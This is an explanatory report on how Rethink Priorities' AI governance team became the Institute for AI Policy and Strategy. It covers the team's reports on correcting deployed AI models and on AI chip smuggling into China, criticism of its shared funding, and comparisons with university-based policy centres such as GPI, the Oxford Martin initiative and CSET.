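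Neither Aird nor RP, in its annual reviews, describes managers delaying, softening or blocking any of the AI team's papers during internal review. RP did say that a number of finished reports from its consultancy work were waiting for publication in 2022, and that a little over half of its research was not public in 2023, either because clients wanted confidentiality or because nobody had time to prepare it. These figures cover the whole organization, and RP did not say how many of the papers concerned AI.

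Aird's plans suggest that review was not a serious obstacle. He promised new recommendations every two to four weeks, which he could hardly have done if he expected each one to wait months for approval. But he was writing publicly about his employer and had little reason to mention disagreements with it.

Rethink Priorities (RP) acknowledged that its staff differed considerably over which causes deserved priority. But most of the known money for its AI work came from grants that RP could use only for AI, which limited how much the team had to compete for funds with RP's work on animals and global health. In November 2022 RP reported that a lack of funds had not notably held back its longtermist department that year, and that the department needed less new money to keep its size than the animal welfare or global health departments did.

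Raising funds was harder in 2023, and kierangreig called funding gaps the main limit on RP's impact. RP still spent about $2.6 million on AI, 23% of the year's total of about $11.4 million, compared with 29% on animal welfare. In June, Aird reported more demand from decision-makers than his staff could meet, and he wanted to hire for several workstreams in the autumn if the team could raise the funds. A separate charity would have found it just as hard to raise money, and perhaps harder without RP's reserves.

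RP's leaders may also have had less attention to give each cause because they had to manage all of them. This is plausible for any organization that works on several causes, but no participant reports that the AIGS team suffered from it.

### What the team received from RP

RP gave the team much of the support that GovAI had to build for itself. At the end of 2022, RP had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, out of 55, in operations and communications, and they served every department. A separate team of 11 with the same proportion of support staff as GovAI in 2024 would have had only seven or eight researchers. However, some of GovAI's support staff ran its fellowship, which the AIGS team did not have to do.

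RP differed most from Oxford in hiring. RP filled 32 posts in 2022 from a few thousand applications, and more than 100 people sent the AIGS team an expression of interest. In March 2023, when FHI was in the third year of its hiring freeze, the team advertised for a research manager. The job was remote, RP could employ people in most countries, and the application was supposed to take less than two hours. Aird urged readers not to rule themselves out because of their backgrounds.

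RP estimated a 35% chance that a lack of people to manage staff and projects would hold it back if it grew as fast as it hoped, and an 8% chance that a lack of operations staff would. The AIGS team's shortage of managers seems to have eased by June 2023, when Aird wrote that the team had enough managers and operations staff to hire more researchers.

RP's size also protected the team from sudden losses. RP expected to end 2022 with about $10.3 million in assets, and after FTX collapsed it wrote that its reserves kept it from feeling existentially threatened. The General Longtermism team lost the funder it had mostly worked with and had to look for a new purpose, but RP did not have to close it.

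In its 2022 review, Rethink Priorities argued that its teams had much better access to staff, money and oversight than they would have had if they "existed independently and solely focused on that priority". The review also asked for donations, so RP had an interest in making this claim. The evidence mostly supports the claim for the AIGS team's first two years.

### A policy project that could leave

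RP thought that some projects could be run outside the organisation. In September 2023 it advertised for one founder or two part-time co-founders to start a programme that would help university students into careers in US AI policy, for example as congressional staff. The idea came from hundreds of hours of research by RP's staff, who had started with a list of hundreds of possible projects.

Rethink Priorities (RP) advertised the role as "not within RP" and the programme as separate from its other activities. RP guaranteed the initial funding and offered help with research and operations through a pilot, such as a campus policy competition. The founder would receive $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work, through a grant or as a contractor, and would have to raise any later funds. After the pilot, depending on its results and the founder's wishes, RP might stay on in a supporting role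 or the programme might become independent. Even then, RP might still handle some of its operations.

Until that point, the founder would not have had the final say. An advisory committee would serve as the programme's provisional governing body, oversee its spending and advise on strategy. This was a stronger role than that of GovAI's first advisory board, which could only make recommendations.

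RP therefore knew how to give a policy project its own identity from the start, and was willing to let it become independent later. RP had itself separated from Rethink Charity in 2020. The AIGS team had started differently, as a group of RP employees with a client already waiting. It built up its staff, grants and publications inside RP before it had its own name.

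## The launch of IAPS and its continuing tie to Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities (RP) launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the autumn of 2023. Its first two major reports are dated 30 September and 4 October. On 20 October, Louise Matsakis reported for the news site Semafor that IAPS had started publishing research in late September (*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, 2023). The AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team still used that name in September, so it changed names within a few weeks.

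Neither organization explained the new name when announcing it. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* briefly announces IAPS and describes its purpose. IAPS's own announcement, which has the same title, is longer but also gives no reason for the name. The closest thing to an official explanation is still Peter Wildeford's May 2024 remark about a better-positioned "banner".

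IAPS planned to combine long research projects with quick briefings "driven by decision-makers' immediate needs", and to bring the technical and policy worlds closer together. Officials who received these briefings could tell from the institute's new name that it worked on AI, which they could not have guessed from the name Rethink Priorities.

### From four workstreams to three teams

The AIGS team had four workstreams in June 2023. IAPS introduced itself with three teams and has since reorganized them.

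| AIGS team, June 2023 | IAPS's introduction | IAPS in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Compute governance | Compute policy |
| China | International governance and China | International strategy |
| US regulation | AI regulation | No separate team |
| Lab governance | No separate team | No separate team |
| – | – | Frontier security |

The compute governance team's work changed least, as the team continued to study the effects of US export controls on chips and how the government could improve them. The regulation team studied how to set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how such an agency could update its rules quickly without making them worse. It looked for answers in the regulation of other industries. The China researchers also began studying international agreements on frontier AI.

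The list of teams did not include lab governance, which had employed three researchers in June. But further down the same page IAPS mentioned work outside "the above four areas", so it had probably deleted a fourth team and forgotten to correct the number. The researchers did not stop this work at the launch, since RP still counted lab governance among IAPS's four main workstreams in its 2023 tax filing, reproduced in the *Rethink Priorities* entry of the nonprofit database Impala. IAPS gave no reason for dropping the team, but the decision fits Michael Aird's plan to shift some attention from AI companies to governments.

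IAPS later changed its mission as well. In 2023 its purpose was to reduce the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. On its homepage, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, it now offers to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". Its executive director, Jenny Marron, wrote at the end of 2025 that the emphasis in policy had moved toward innovation and infrastructure. IAPS seems to have adapted its language to this shift in Washington. RP could hardly have rewritten its own mission this way, because that mission also had to cover animal welfare and global health.

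At its launch, IAPS had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London, Oxford and elsewhere. The AIGS team had recruited for remote work, so these locations probably reflect where people already lived. Washington later became more important to IAPS, which reported that its meetings and briefings there expanded significantly in 2025.

### A think tank without its own charity

RP wrote in its tax filing that its AI department had "launched into a new think tank". In the same filing, it listed eight projects that it had sponsored or incubated in 2023, including the research groups Epoch and Apollo Research, but did not list IAPS among them. It reported IAPS as one of its own programmes, alongside animal welfare, so it seems to have initially treated IAPS as a renamed department.

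The description had changed by May 2024, when EA Forum's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* entry called IAPS a fiscally sponsored project of RP. IAPS's *Governance* page still did so in April 2026. Usually an outside group asks a charity to sponsor it, as Epoch did with RP, but here RP's own employees became the sponsored project.

The new description does not seem to have given IAPS any more power, and IAPS still answers to RP's board. US law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby, and any lobbying by IAPS would count towards RP's limit. If IAPS's director wanted to spend heavily on lobbying Congress for a bill on chip exports, and RP's animal welfare staff wanted to lobby for a farming bill in the same year, RP's board might have to choose between them. As a separate charity, IAPS would have its own limit and its own board.

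RP's sponsorship of IAPS has probably lasted into late 2026. RP was the receiving charity for a 2025 grant to IAPS, and IAPS mentions no separation in its review of that year or on its homepage. IAPS also doesn't describe the sponsorship as temporary, whereas GovAI described its own that way when it joined Effective Ventures.

The two organizations also share people. Aird was acting co-director of IAPS in October 2023, and Wildeford was its chief strategy officer by the end of 2025.

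IAPS calls "intellectual independence" one of its core values. It can have this without legal independence, as long as RP's board lets IAPS researchers reach their own conclusions. The launch gave IAPS its own name, an agenda it could revise without regard to RP's other causes, and an audience of officials who might never have heard of RP.

### Correcting an AI model after its release

In September, IAPS published *Deployment corrections*, by the lab governance researchers O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023). It examined what an AI company should do if it discovers that a model already in use is dangerous. Tests before release cannot find every risk, partly because people later find new uses for a model or connect it to other software. The researchers adapted incident response, which organizations use to prepare for and deal with cyberattacks.

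A deployment correction can be mild or drastic. A company can:

- restrict particular users;
- limit how often people may use the model;
- remove a capability or feature;
- forbid certain uses;
- shut the model down.

It can also combine these measures. O'Brien and his colleagues divided the process into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

Suppose a company's model turns out to write effective malware when users connect it to a new programming tool. If the company has prepared, it has already decided what evidence would trigger a response and who may order one. Its monitoring staff notice the pattern in the model's logs. The company blocks the accounts involved and disables the connection to the tool, while other customers keep using the model. It then looks for the cause, repairs the model and decides whether to restore the connection.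 Without preparation, managers might have to choose between shutting the model down completely and leaving it running while they argued about what to do.

O'Brien and colleagues recognized that a company might have reasons not to act. A correction can harm the company, and the first to withdraw a popular feature may lose customers to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous. This coordination problem is an argument for rules that apply to all developers, although the report was about what a company could do on its own.

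The framework also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, so it offers little help with openly released ones. In an appendix, the researchers considered computing power as a second point of oversight. For example, a cloud provider might stop running a dangerous model for a customer, though this would not help against someone with enough chips of their own.

It is hard to find anyone outside IAPS who used *Deployment corrections*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the framework and a diagram of the process, but it calls *Deployment corrections* "our report", so the writers were reusing their own work. RP listed the report among its 2023 achievements but named no company that had adopted its recommendations. Companies may have used it privately, since they seldom publish the sources of their internal procedures.

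### Estimating how many chips smugglers could move

Erich Grunewald, a former programmer on the compute team, wrote most of the second report, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023). It examines how many advanced chips could reach China despite the US export controls of October 2022. The controls covered chips above fixed thresholds for computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia could not sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, so it made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. Because the thresholds were fixed, the best chips available elsewhere would increasingly outperform those that could legally be sold to China, making smuggling more attractive.

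The report defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 chips a year. By one estimate, OpenAI had used about that many to train GPT-4. Chinese companies that rented chips from foreign cloud providers, or ran their own data centres abroad, did not count as smugglers because both practices were legal.

Grunewald and Aird had little public evidence about chip smuggling, so they imagined how smugglers backed by the Chinese state might proceed. They spoke to experts on export enforcement and to people who had bought AI chips or worked for chip makers. They also compared possible transit countries by chip demand, strength of legal system, relations with China and port size. They thought the most likely routes ran through ten places, including Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

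They then estimated the results of two schemes for 2025. In the first, smugglers set up shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. In the second, they set up a few real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or server manufacturers, and send a large share of them to China. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Shell companies | Cloud companies as fronts | Overall judgment |
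|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 1,500 (10–190,000) | 14,000 (900–210,000) | 5,500 (150–200,000) |
| Chance of more than 25,000 | 13% | 33% | About 20% |
| Added cost per H100 | 14% | 1.6% | – |

The first estimate involved a lot of guesswork. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 distributors in the transit countries and assumed there would be 1.7 times as many by 2025. They gave each a 60% chance of supplying smugglers at any given time. They also assumed that an average of three shell companies would buy from each distributor, that each company would order 100 chips a year, and that about 2% of the chips would be lost on the way.

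Multiplying these central values gives about 6,300 chips, roughly four times the 1,500 their model produced. The listed assumptions therefore do not reproduce the result on their own, although the difference is small compared with a range of 10 to 190,000. They published their code, so others could check the calculation.

Their overall estimate is lower than the one for cloud companies, partly because they suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. The estimate applies only if people connected to the Chinese state try to smuggle on a large scale and the US takes no new measures against them. For 2023, they expected the actual number of smuggled chips to be in the hundreds, with a range of 25 to 5,000.

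### What the smuggling report recommended

Grunewald and Aird addressed their recommendations to US policymakers. Their report is more than 80 pages long, including references, but for readers with little time it opens with an abstract, a two-page summary and a longer summary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, had the main responsibility for enforcement. It had nine export control officers abroad. The one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, several of which were likely transit countries. In 2021, BIS officers made about 1,000 checks on the buyers and uses of exported goods, across all controlled products. The bureau's 2023 budget was $191 million, less than that of the National Endowment for the Arts.

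Grunewald and Aird were confident about two recommendations. Congress should give BIS more money, and about $50 million extra would make large-scale smuggling substantially less likely. BIS should also require companies to report exports of advanced chips and keep a register of who owns them outside the US. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them. If a Malaysian cloud company had registered 2,000 chips and could show only 300, BIS would have a reason to investigate.

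Grunewald and Aird acknowledged that the register would have a gap. Smugglers could buy chips inside the US and send them to China under a false label. Because nobody would have declared the chips as exports, they would never enter the register. BIS could close the gap by requiring reports of domestic sales too, but Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether it had the authority.

They thought four other ideas deserved further study:

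- stricter checks on customers by chip exporters;
- licences for exports to likely transit countries;
- a programme in which several US agencies would protect the chip supply chain;
- inspections by Southeast Asian governments.

The US was already moving towards wider licensing, so IAPS cannot take credit for the idea. In August 2023 Nvidia had disclosed that the government intended to restrict sales to some customers in the Middle East.

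### How the estimates held up

Later research suggests that the estimate for 2025 was much too low. In June 2025 Grunewald published a paper with Tim Fist, who researches technology and national security. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025).

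Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a still larger estimate of the computing power smuggled through the end of 2025, equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Evidence from indictments and news investigations alone pointed to nearly 300,000.

The figures are not directly comparable. Epoch added up chips from several years and converted them into H100 equivalents, so one newer chip can count as more than one. The 2023 forecast was for the number of chips in a single year. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 5,500 and several hundred thousand. RP also sponsored Epoch in 2023, so Epoch had some connection to IAPS.

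The low forecast did not undermine the report's main recommendations, since more smuggling strengthens the case for stricter enforcement. But it could have misled a reader who looked only at the central figure and missed the more useful warning, a one-in-five chance of more than 25,000 chips. Someone in Congress might have decided that the central figure of 5,500, about a fifth of what one leading model had needed, did not justify another $50 million.

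### Who used the smuggling research

The report reached Washington largely through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent think tank that published Fist and Grunewald's working paper on chip smuggling on 24 October 2023. Fist, then at CNAS, had commented on the IAPS report before its publication. He led the work on the new paper, which built on the report and cut its six recommendations to four, according to IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*.

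This gave Grunewald's research an established publisher within three weeks. CNAS was the kind of credible partner the AIGS team had been looking for in June. The IAPS name alone would not have given the research the same credibility, because IAPS was less than a month old and few people in Washington could have known of it.

Grunewald and Fist also tried to influence policy directly. CNAS's *Erich Grunewald* profile lists their joint comments on a US interim final rule about advanced chips. Such a rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Like GovAI's submissions to American agencies, the comments show whom Grunewald and Fist tried to persuade, but not whether they succeeded.

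RP gave several examples of interest in the work in its tax filing. *The Times* had mentioned the smuggling report prominently. That report and a second paper, on security features built into chips, had led to requests for their authors to give briefings, including roundtable discussions that CNAS helped to host and a podcast by the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. RP also reported positive feedback from senior US policymakers but did not name them.

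IAPS's strongest claims about influence concern later work. In its annual review, IAPS (2025) wrote that two bills in Congress incorporated its research. It said the Chip Security Act drew on its work on verifying where chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on its proposal for a BIS whistleblower programme. IAPS also said the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations.

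The six recommendations of 2023 did not include location checks or rewards for whistleblowers, although Grunewald and Aird had suggested that governments might one day need to track every AI chip through its hardware. The first report is therefore only indirectly connected to the bills. IAPS had kept people working on the same problem for two years and had new proposals when legislators became interested. Its account would be more convincing if it quoted the bills' sponsors on where their ideas came from.

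IAPS has also become better known. It reported being featured in the media more than 40 times in 2025, including in *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *TIME*. Wildeford discussed artificial general intelligence on the satirical television programme *The Daily Show*. IAPS hired ten staff that year and chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. As with GovAI, greater public interest in AI probably explains part of the growth.

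### Grants to IAPS

IAPS's initial funding came from grants to RP, mainly the $2.7 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded in 2022. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS's salaries and other running costs, including researcher training. In April, it added $828,049 for the same purposes, for a combined total of about $3.7 million.

Open Philanthropy named IAPS as the recipient of both grants, whereas its earlier grants for AI governance research had gone to RP. IAPS now had its own record with its main funder, although RP remained legally responsible for the money.

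These were large sums for an organization of IAPS's size. RP's tax filing lists IAPS's 2023 spending as $1.5 million, while RP elsewhere reported spending about $2.6 million on AI that year. RP did not explain the difference, but the higher figure may include overheads or other AI projects. Depending on which figure is used, the January grant alone would have paid for between 13 months and almost two years of IAPS's work at the 2023 rate.

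IAPS also received support in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, who had given to GovAI as well, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* entry lists $272,000, plus $300,000 in matching funds. Even with the full match, this is about 15% of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2024, and it came from a donor with similar concerns about AI.

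### The criticism of shared funding

The press looked into IAPS's backers almost as soon as IAPS began to publish. In her article for Semafor, Matsakis named it among several well-funded AI think tanks that had recently appeared in Washington, most linked to effective altruism. She traced its money through RP to Open Philanthropy, and then to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. *Politico* had also recently reported on the growing influence of such groups in the US and the UK.

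Citing an anonymous source, Matsakis wrote that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Neither think tank replied to her questions. The source was evidently right, since CNAS published its paper with Grunewald four days later. The two think tanks did nothing improper by writing a paper together, but IAPS could have said so when Matsakis asked.

Her article also shows a drawback of the new name. She described IAPS as a new organization that RP funded, but it was an RP team that had worked on AI governance for about two years. Readers could easily have concluded that donors had just created it to influence Congress. IAPS's introduction page did not mention RP or effective altruism, so it did little to prevent the misunderstanding.

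Matsakis's main criticism was that the new groups might differ on details but belonged to the same ideological tradition, whose main fear was that AI could displace humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. She saw good reasons not to make this fear the main concern of AI policy, and wanted lawmakers to hear from people outside that tradition as well.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute this tradition's rise partly to its close relationship with major donors. They also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They trace this uniformity to a small number of early thinkers and to shared habits of reasoning. On this view, it is older than most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and a wider range of donors might not end it.

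A single large donor can reinforce a shared view without telling anyone what to write. Open Philanthropy can fund researchers who already share its concerns, while those who consider an AI catastrophe unlikely have to look for money elsewhere. The researchers it funds may be sincere and their findings may be right, but when several of them agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had come to the subject by different routes.

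For example, Grunewald worked on both the IAPS report and the CNAS paper on smuggling, and both organizations received money from Open Philanthropy. An official who received the two documents in October 2023 might have thought that two think tanks had separately reached the same conclusion. CNAS identified Grunewald as an IAPS researcher, so a careful reader could have noticed that connection, but would have needed an article like Matsakis's to learn about the common funder.

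Renaming the team did not change its dependence on Open Philanthropy, which would have had just as much influence over it under the old name. The new name can make this dependence harder to see, though, because IAPS and RP look like two organizations but are legally one.

IAPS's published policy is to accept no money from for-profit organizations, and none that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. Its funds come only from nonprofit philanthropic organizations and individuals. The ban on corporate money is valuable because IAPS recommends rules for Nvidia and the AI companies. IAPS also states the ban more firmly than GovAI, which said only that it did not "currently" accept such money.

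The second rule is weaker, because IAPS itself judges which money would compromise it. An institute that pays most of its salaries from one foundation's grants would find it very hard to conclude that those grants compromised it. The policy sets no limit on the share of IAPS's budget that may come from a single donor.

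## Policy and research teams that universities kept

GovAI left a university and IAPS never belonged to one. If university administration prevents policy work, teams that stayed in universities should do little of it. Three teams are useful comparisons: the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same Oxford faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI); the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in another part of Oxford; and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington.

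FHI itself did a good deal of policy work. Sandberg names eight people from FHI who were invited to present to the UK Parliament. Several junior researchers took secondments in government. In 2021, during the hiring freeze, FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how the UK could withstand extreme risks. It appeared under the name of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a separate organization, so FHI did not have to publish it through Oxford. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

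Some readers thought a university was the wrong place for such work. In the discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter objected to an FHI paper that proposed a national institute for biological security, but accepted that its conclusion might be right. Another replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. Social scientists do, but FHI was in a philosophy faculty, where colleagues had less reason to see a proposal for a new government body as normal research.

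### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the closest comparison with FHI. Both belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, moved into Trajan House in 2021 and received funding from Open Philanthropy. GPI studied how to do the most good, at first mainly through philosophy and economics. It began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Global Priorities Institute*.

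The faculty treated the two institutes' hiring differently. GPI held a recruitment round in philosophy in autumn 2020, at about the time the freeze reached FHI. The three people it chose started in August 2021, October 2021 and January 2022. By then GPI had 15 full-time researchers, according to its report on 2020–21, and was planning to hire a research manager. GPI may have issued the contracts before the freeze began, but the faculty evidently let the new researchers start.

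Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". That is, outsiders could more easily recognize its work as philosophy or economics and judge it by the usual standards. GPI hired postdoctoral researchers, aimed to publish in prestigious journals, and ran annual lectures named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. In 2020–21, 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere took part in its workshops.

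GPI often studied subjects as strange as FHI's. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague had introduced the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people underestimate the risk of some catastrophes because nobody would have survived to record the worst ones. GPI's Teruji Thomas wrote a paper against the idea. He also published a new argument in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* about whether we live in a computer simulation, a question Bostrom had made famous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thought many GPI papers would have made just as much sense coming from FHI.

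Longtermism was GPI's first and main theme, but GPI also employed a persistent critic of it, David Thorstad, who argued in leading ethics journals that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. Such disagreement is normal in a philosophy faculty, and it would have made GPI harder to dismiss as a campaign group.

GPI's directors probably helped too. The first, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher, and the second, Eva Vivalt, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she planned to return in the autumn to teach. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to bring senior people from other disciplines to FHI, yet the same faculty accommodated an economist as head of GPI. Because Vivalt was on leave, she did not have to give up a permanent post for a temporary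 one. FHI might have used the same arrangement for some of its senior candidates.

GPI also began with much less money. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* records £2.4 million over five years for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records an award to FHI in the same year of up to £13.4 million over three years, or about nine times as much per year. The faculty could presumably handle five new posts at GPI more easily than the dozens that FHI's grant might have supported.

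Some of GPI's later funding came through Effective Ventures, the charity that was also GovAI's legal host, rather than directly through the university. Open Philanthropy gave £2,065,000 this way in February 2023 for GPI's operating costs. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* records another £2,395,000 from Open Philanthropy, given through Effective Ventures and Oxford together. Open Philanthropy did not explain the arrangement, but the arrangement suggests that even a group on better terms with the faculty found it useful to have a charity that could pay some of its bills.

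GPI is weaker evidence about policy work, because it did not attempt much. It worried about becoming too "ivory-tower", but its remedy was closer contact with people who set priorities within effective altruism. Some of its research was close to policy. It ran a year-long pilot project on politics and institutions, which led to work on how democracies could represent future generations, and in 2024 its researchers contributed to a submission to a UN body on AI governance. Greaves also co-wrote Anderljung's paper on how society could adapt to AI. None of this shows how the faculty would have reacted if GPI had tried to hire a team of former officials.

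Despite its academic respectability, the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. The institute gives no reason on its closing page. Money may have been the reason, since a four-year grant that Open Philanthropy made in June 2021 would have run out at about that time, but this may be a coincidence.

Another possible explanation is hostility to effective altruism. An anonymous former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, apparently because of personal grudges. This is one person's impression from outside the university, and hostility does not explain why GPI could recruit while FHI could not.

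### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

While the Faculty of Philosophy was closing FHI, another part of Oxford was building a group to study AI governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a news item dated 15 February 2024, two months before FHI closed. That day, Lisa Monaco, the US Deputy Attorney General, announced a programme on AI in criminal justice. The initiative's co-director, Robert Trager, was already speaking as an Oxford academic in October 2023, according to the university's events site OxTalks, so the initiative probably started around then or soon afterwards.

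Trager is a political scientist who specializes in international relations. Michael Osborne, the other co-director, works on machine learning. Osborne was earlier connected with FHI through a programme on the impacts of future technology that began in 2011, where he and Carl Frey developed the estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls the estimate widely cited and widely misunderstood.

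The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which brings together researchers from different disciplines to work on global problems. The school also supplied 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016. Sandberg recalls that under its director, Ian Goldin, researchers had to answer the question "so what?" as well as do good research, and that the school supported efforts to reach policymakers around the world if they had a good answer. FHI therefore had a sponsor at Oxford that wanted policy work, but the Faculty of Philosophy controlled FHI's appointments. Toby Ord, formerly of FHI, now works on AI governance at the school.

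Trager did not have to leave GovAI to run the initiative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Robert Trager* also lists him as GovAI's international governance lead and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. His roles, like Garfinkel's two posts in 2021, suggest that Oxford had no general ban on outside work when it refused Dafoe's dual appointment.

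In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a technical AI governance programme within the initiative. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, the grant will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. A university already has contracts, pay scales and selection procedures for all three groups. If the grant had been for software engineers or former trade officials, administrators would have had more to work out, as they did with Kulveit's forecasting project.

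The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's policy audience is much broader than GPI's. The initiative held a meeting in New Delhi for senior government and scientific figures before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, and Trager had roles at two AI summits in South Korea and Switzerland in May 2024. The initiative also reports in its newsletters a growing team and visits to China, the United States and Canada. In April 2024, it held an event on how cloud providers could help regulate AI, a subject GovAI's policy team was also studying.

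Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* goes further and credits the initiative with shaping debates at the UN and in the EU, the UK and the US. It cites affiliates in senior roles at the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They can carry research into government, but they may have got their jobs for other reasons, and the school has an interest in advertising its programmes. The meetings and appointments are better evidence of access than of influence, but they show that a team can do AI policy work from inside Oxford.

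### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET was a policy organization from the start. Georgetown launched it in 2019 within the Walsh School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and other officials, and Open Philanthropy provided $55 million over five years. That was $11 million a year, nearly twice the annual value of FHI's 2018 award, so size alone does not explain why a university finds a research group hard to manage.

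The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The centre hired people with government experience as well as academics and data scientists. Many of the people from government would have lacked the academic background that the faculty expected of FHI's hires, but in a school of foreign service, years in government are a normal qualification for teaching or writing about security.

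CSET writes reports and briefings for officials, and its researchers have testified before Congress. It also translates Chinese policy documents into English. Officials can use a translation the same day, though producing one would do little for a philosopher's academic reputation. Matheny left for the White House in 2021. Helen Toner, who sat on GovAI's first advisory board, was among CSET's early leaders.

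CSET is a less useful guide to what FHI could have done because Georgetown is in Washington. CSET's researchers work near Congress, and American universities have long employed former officials between periods in government. Oxford has links with Whitehall, but people move less freely between universities and government in Britain.

### Which differences mattered

The table compares the three teams with FHI. The grants are the 2018 awards to FHI and GPI, the 2025 award to the Oxford Martin initiative, and CSET's founding grant, all from Open Philanthropy.

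| | FHI | GPI | Oxford Martin initiative | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Faculty of Philosophy | Faculty of Philosophy | Interdisciplinary research school | School of foreign service |
| Fit with its home's standards | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Grant | Up to £13.4 million over 3 years | £2.4 million over 5 years | £4.3 million over 4 years | $55 million over 5 years |
| Policy work | One aim among several | Little | Central | Central |
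| Outcome | Hiring freeze from 2020, closed in 2024 | New staff in 2021–22, closed in 2025 | Active by February 2024, growing since | Outlived its founding grant |

A policy mandate does not seem to cause trouble by itself, since the two teams with the clearest mandates have done well in their universities and GPI closed although it did little policy work. Grant size is not a good predictor either, because CSET received the most. The terms of the funding may matter more. GPI's first grant and the Oxford Martin grant paid for posts that a university knows how to fill, while FHI had a large sum it could spend on almost any kind of researcher.

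The home department explains more, but not everything, since FHI and GPI shared one. The factor that best fits all four cases is whether the department recognized the team's work as the kind it valued. Philosophers could see the merit of a GPI paper in *Ethics*, and a school of foreign service can see the merit of a briefing on Chinese chip makers. FHI's governance team lacked this advantage because it wrote about treaties and AI companies in a philosophy faculty. Moving to the Martin School or the Blavatnik School might have solved part of its problem and kept it in Oxford.

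Personal relationships are a serious alternative explanation. FHI had neglected its relations with the faculty, while GPI had a founding director from within the discipline and no comparable public record of disputes. GPI's good relations could have come from its conventional research, its director's standing, or both. A more diplomatic director than Bostrom might have kept an equally strange institute out of trouble.

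Four teams are also too few to separate causes that occur together. Three of them were at one university, and all four received money from the same foundation. The Oxford Martin initiative developed after ChatGPT's release, when governments were eager for advice and a university had more to gain from offering it. It is also younger than FHI was when FHI had its first serious conflict with the faculty. Teams that a university refused to set up would leave little record, so looking only at existing centres makes universities seem more welcoming than they are. The cases can refute the claim that university administration always prevents policy work, but they cannot show how often it does.

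### What a nonprofit has to replace

Even after years of complaints about paperwork, FHI's senior staff were reluctant to lose what came with their association with Oxford.

The Oxford name was probably the largest part of what the university provided. In a 2018 poem about Oxford's thousand meetings, emails and rules, Bostrom also explained why FHI was there. Among people in academic gowns, he wrote, its "unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". An institute that studied human extinction and machine superintelligence in 2005 needed this protection badly. AI governance needed it less by 2021, when officials were already taking an interest, so GovAI could give up the Oxford name and lose less than FHI would have in its early years.

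A university's standing also helps a young team get meetings. The Oxford Martin initiative hosted a speech by Monaco near the start of its recorded activity. When IAPS was equally new, it relied on CNAS to bring its smuggling research to Washington. A nonprofit needs several years of good work or a well-known partner to earn a comparable reputation.

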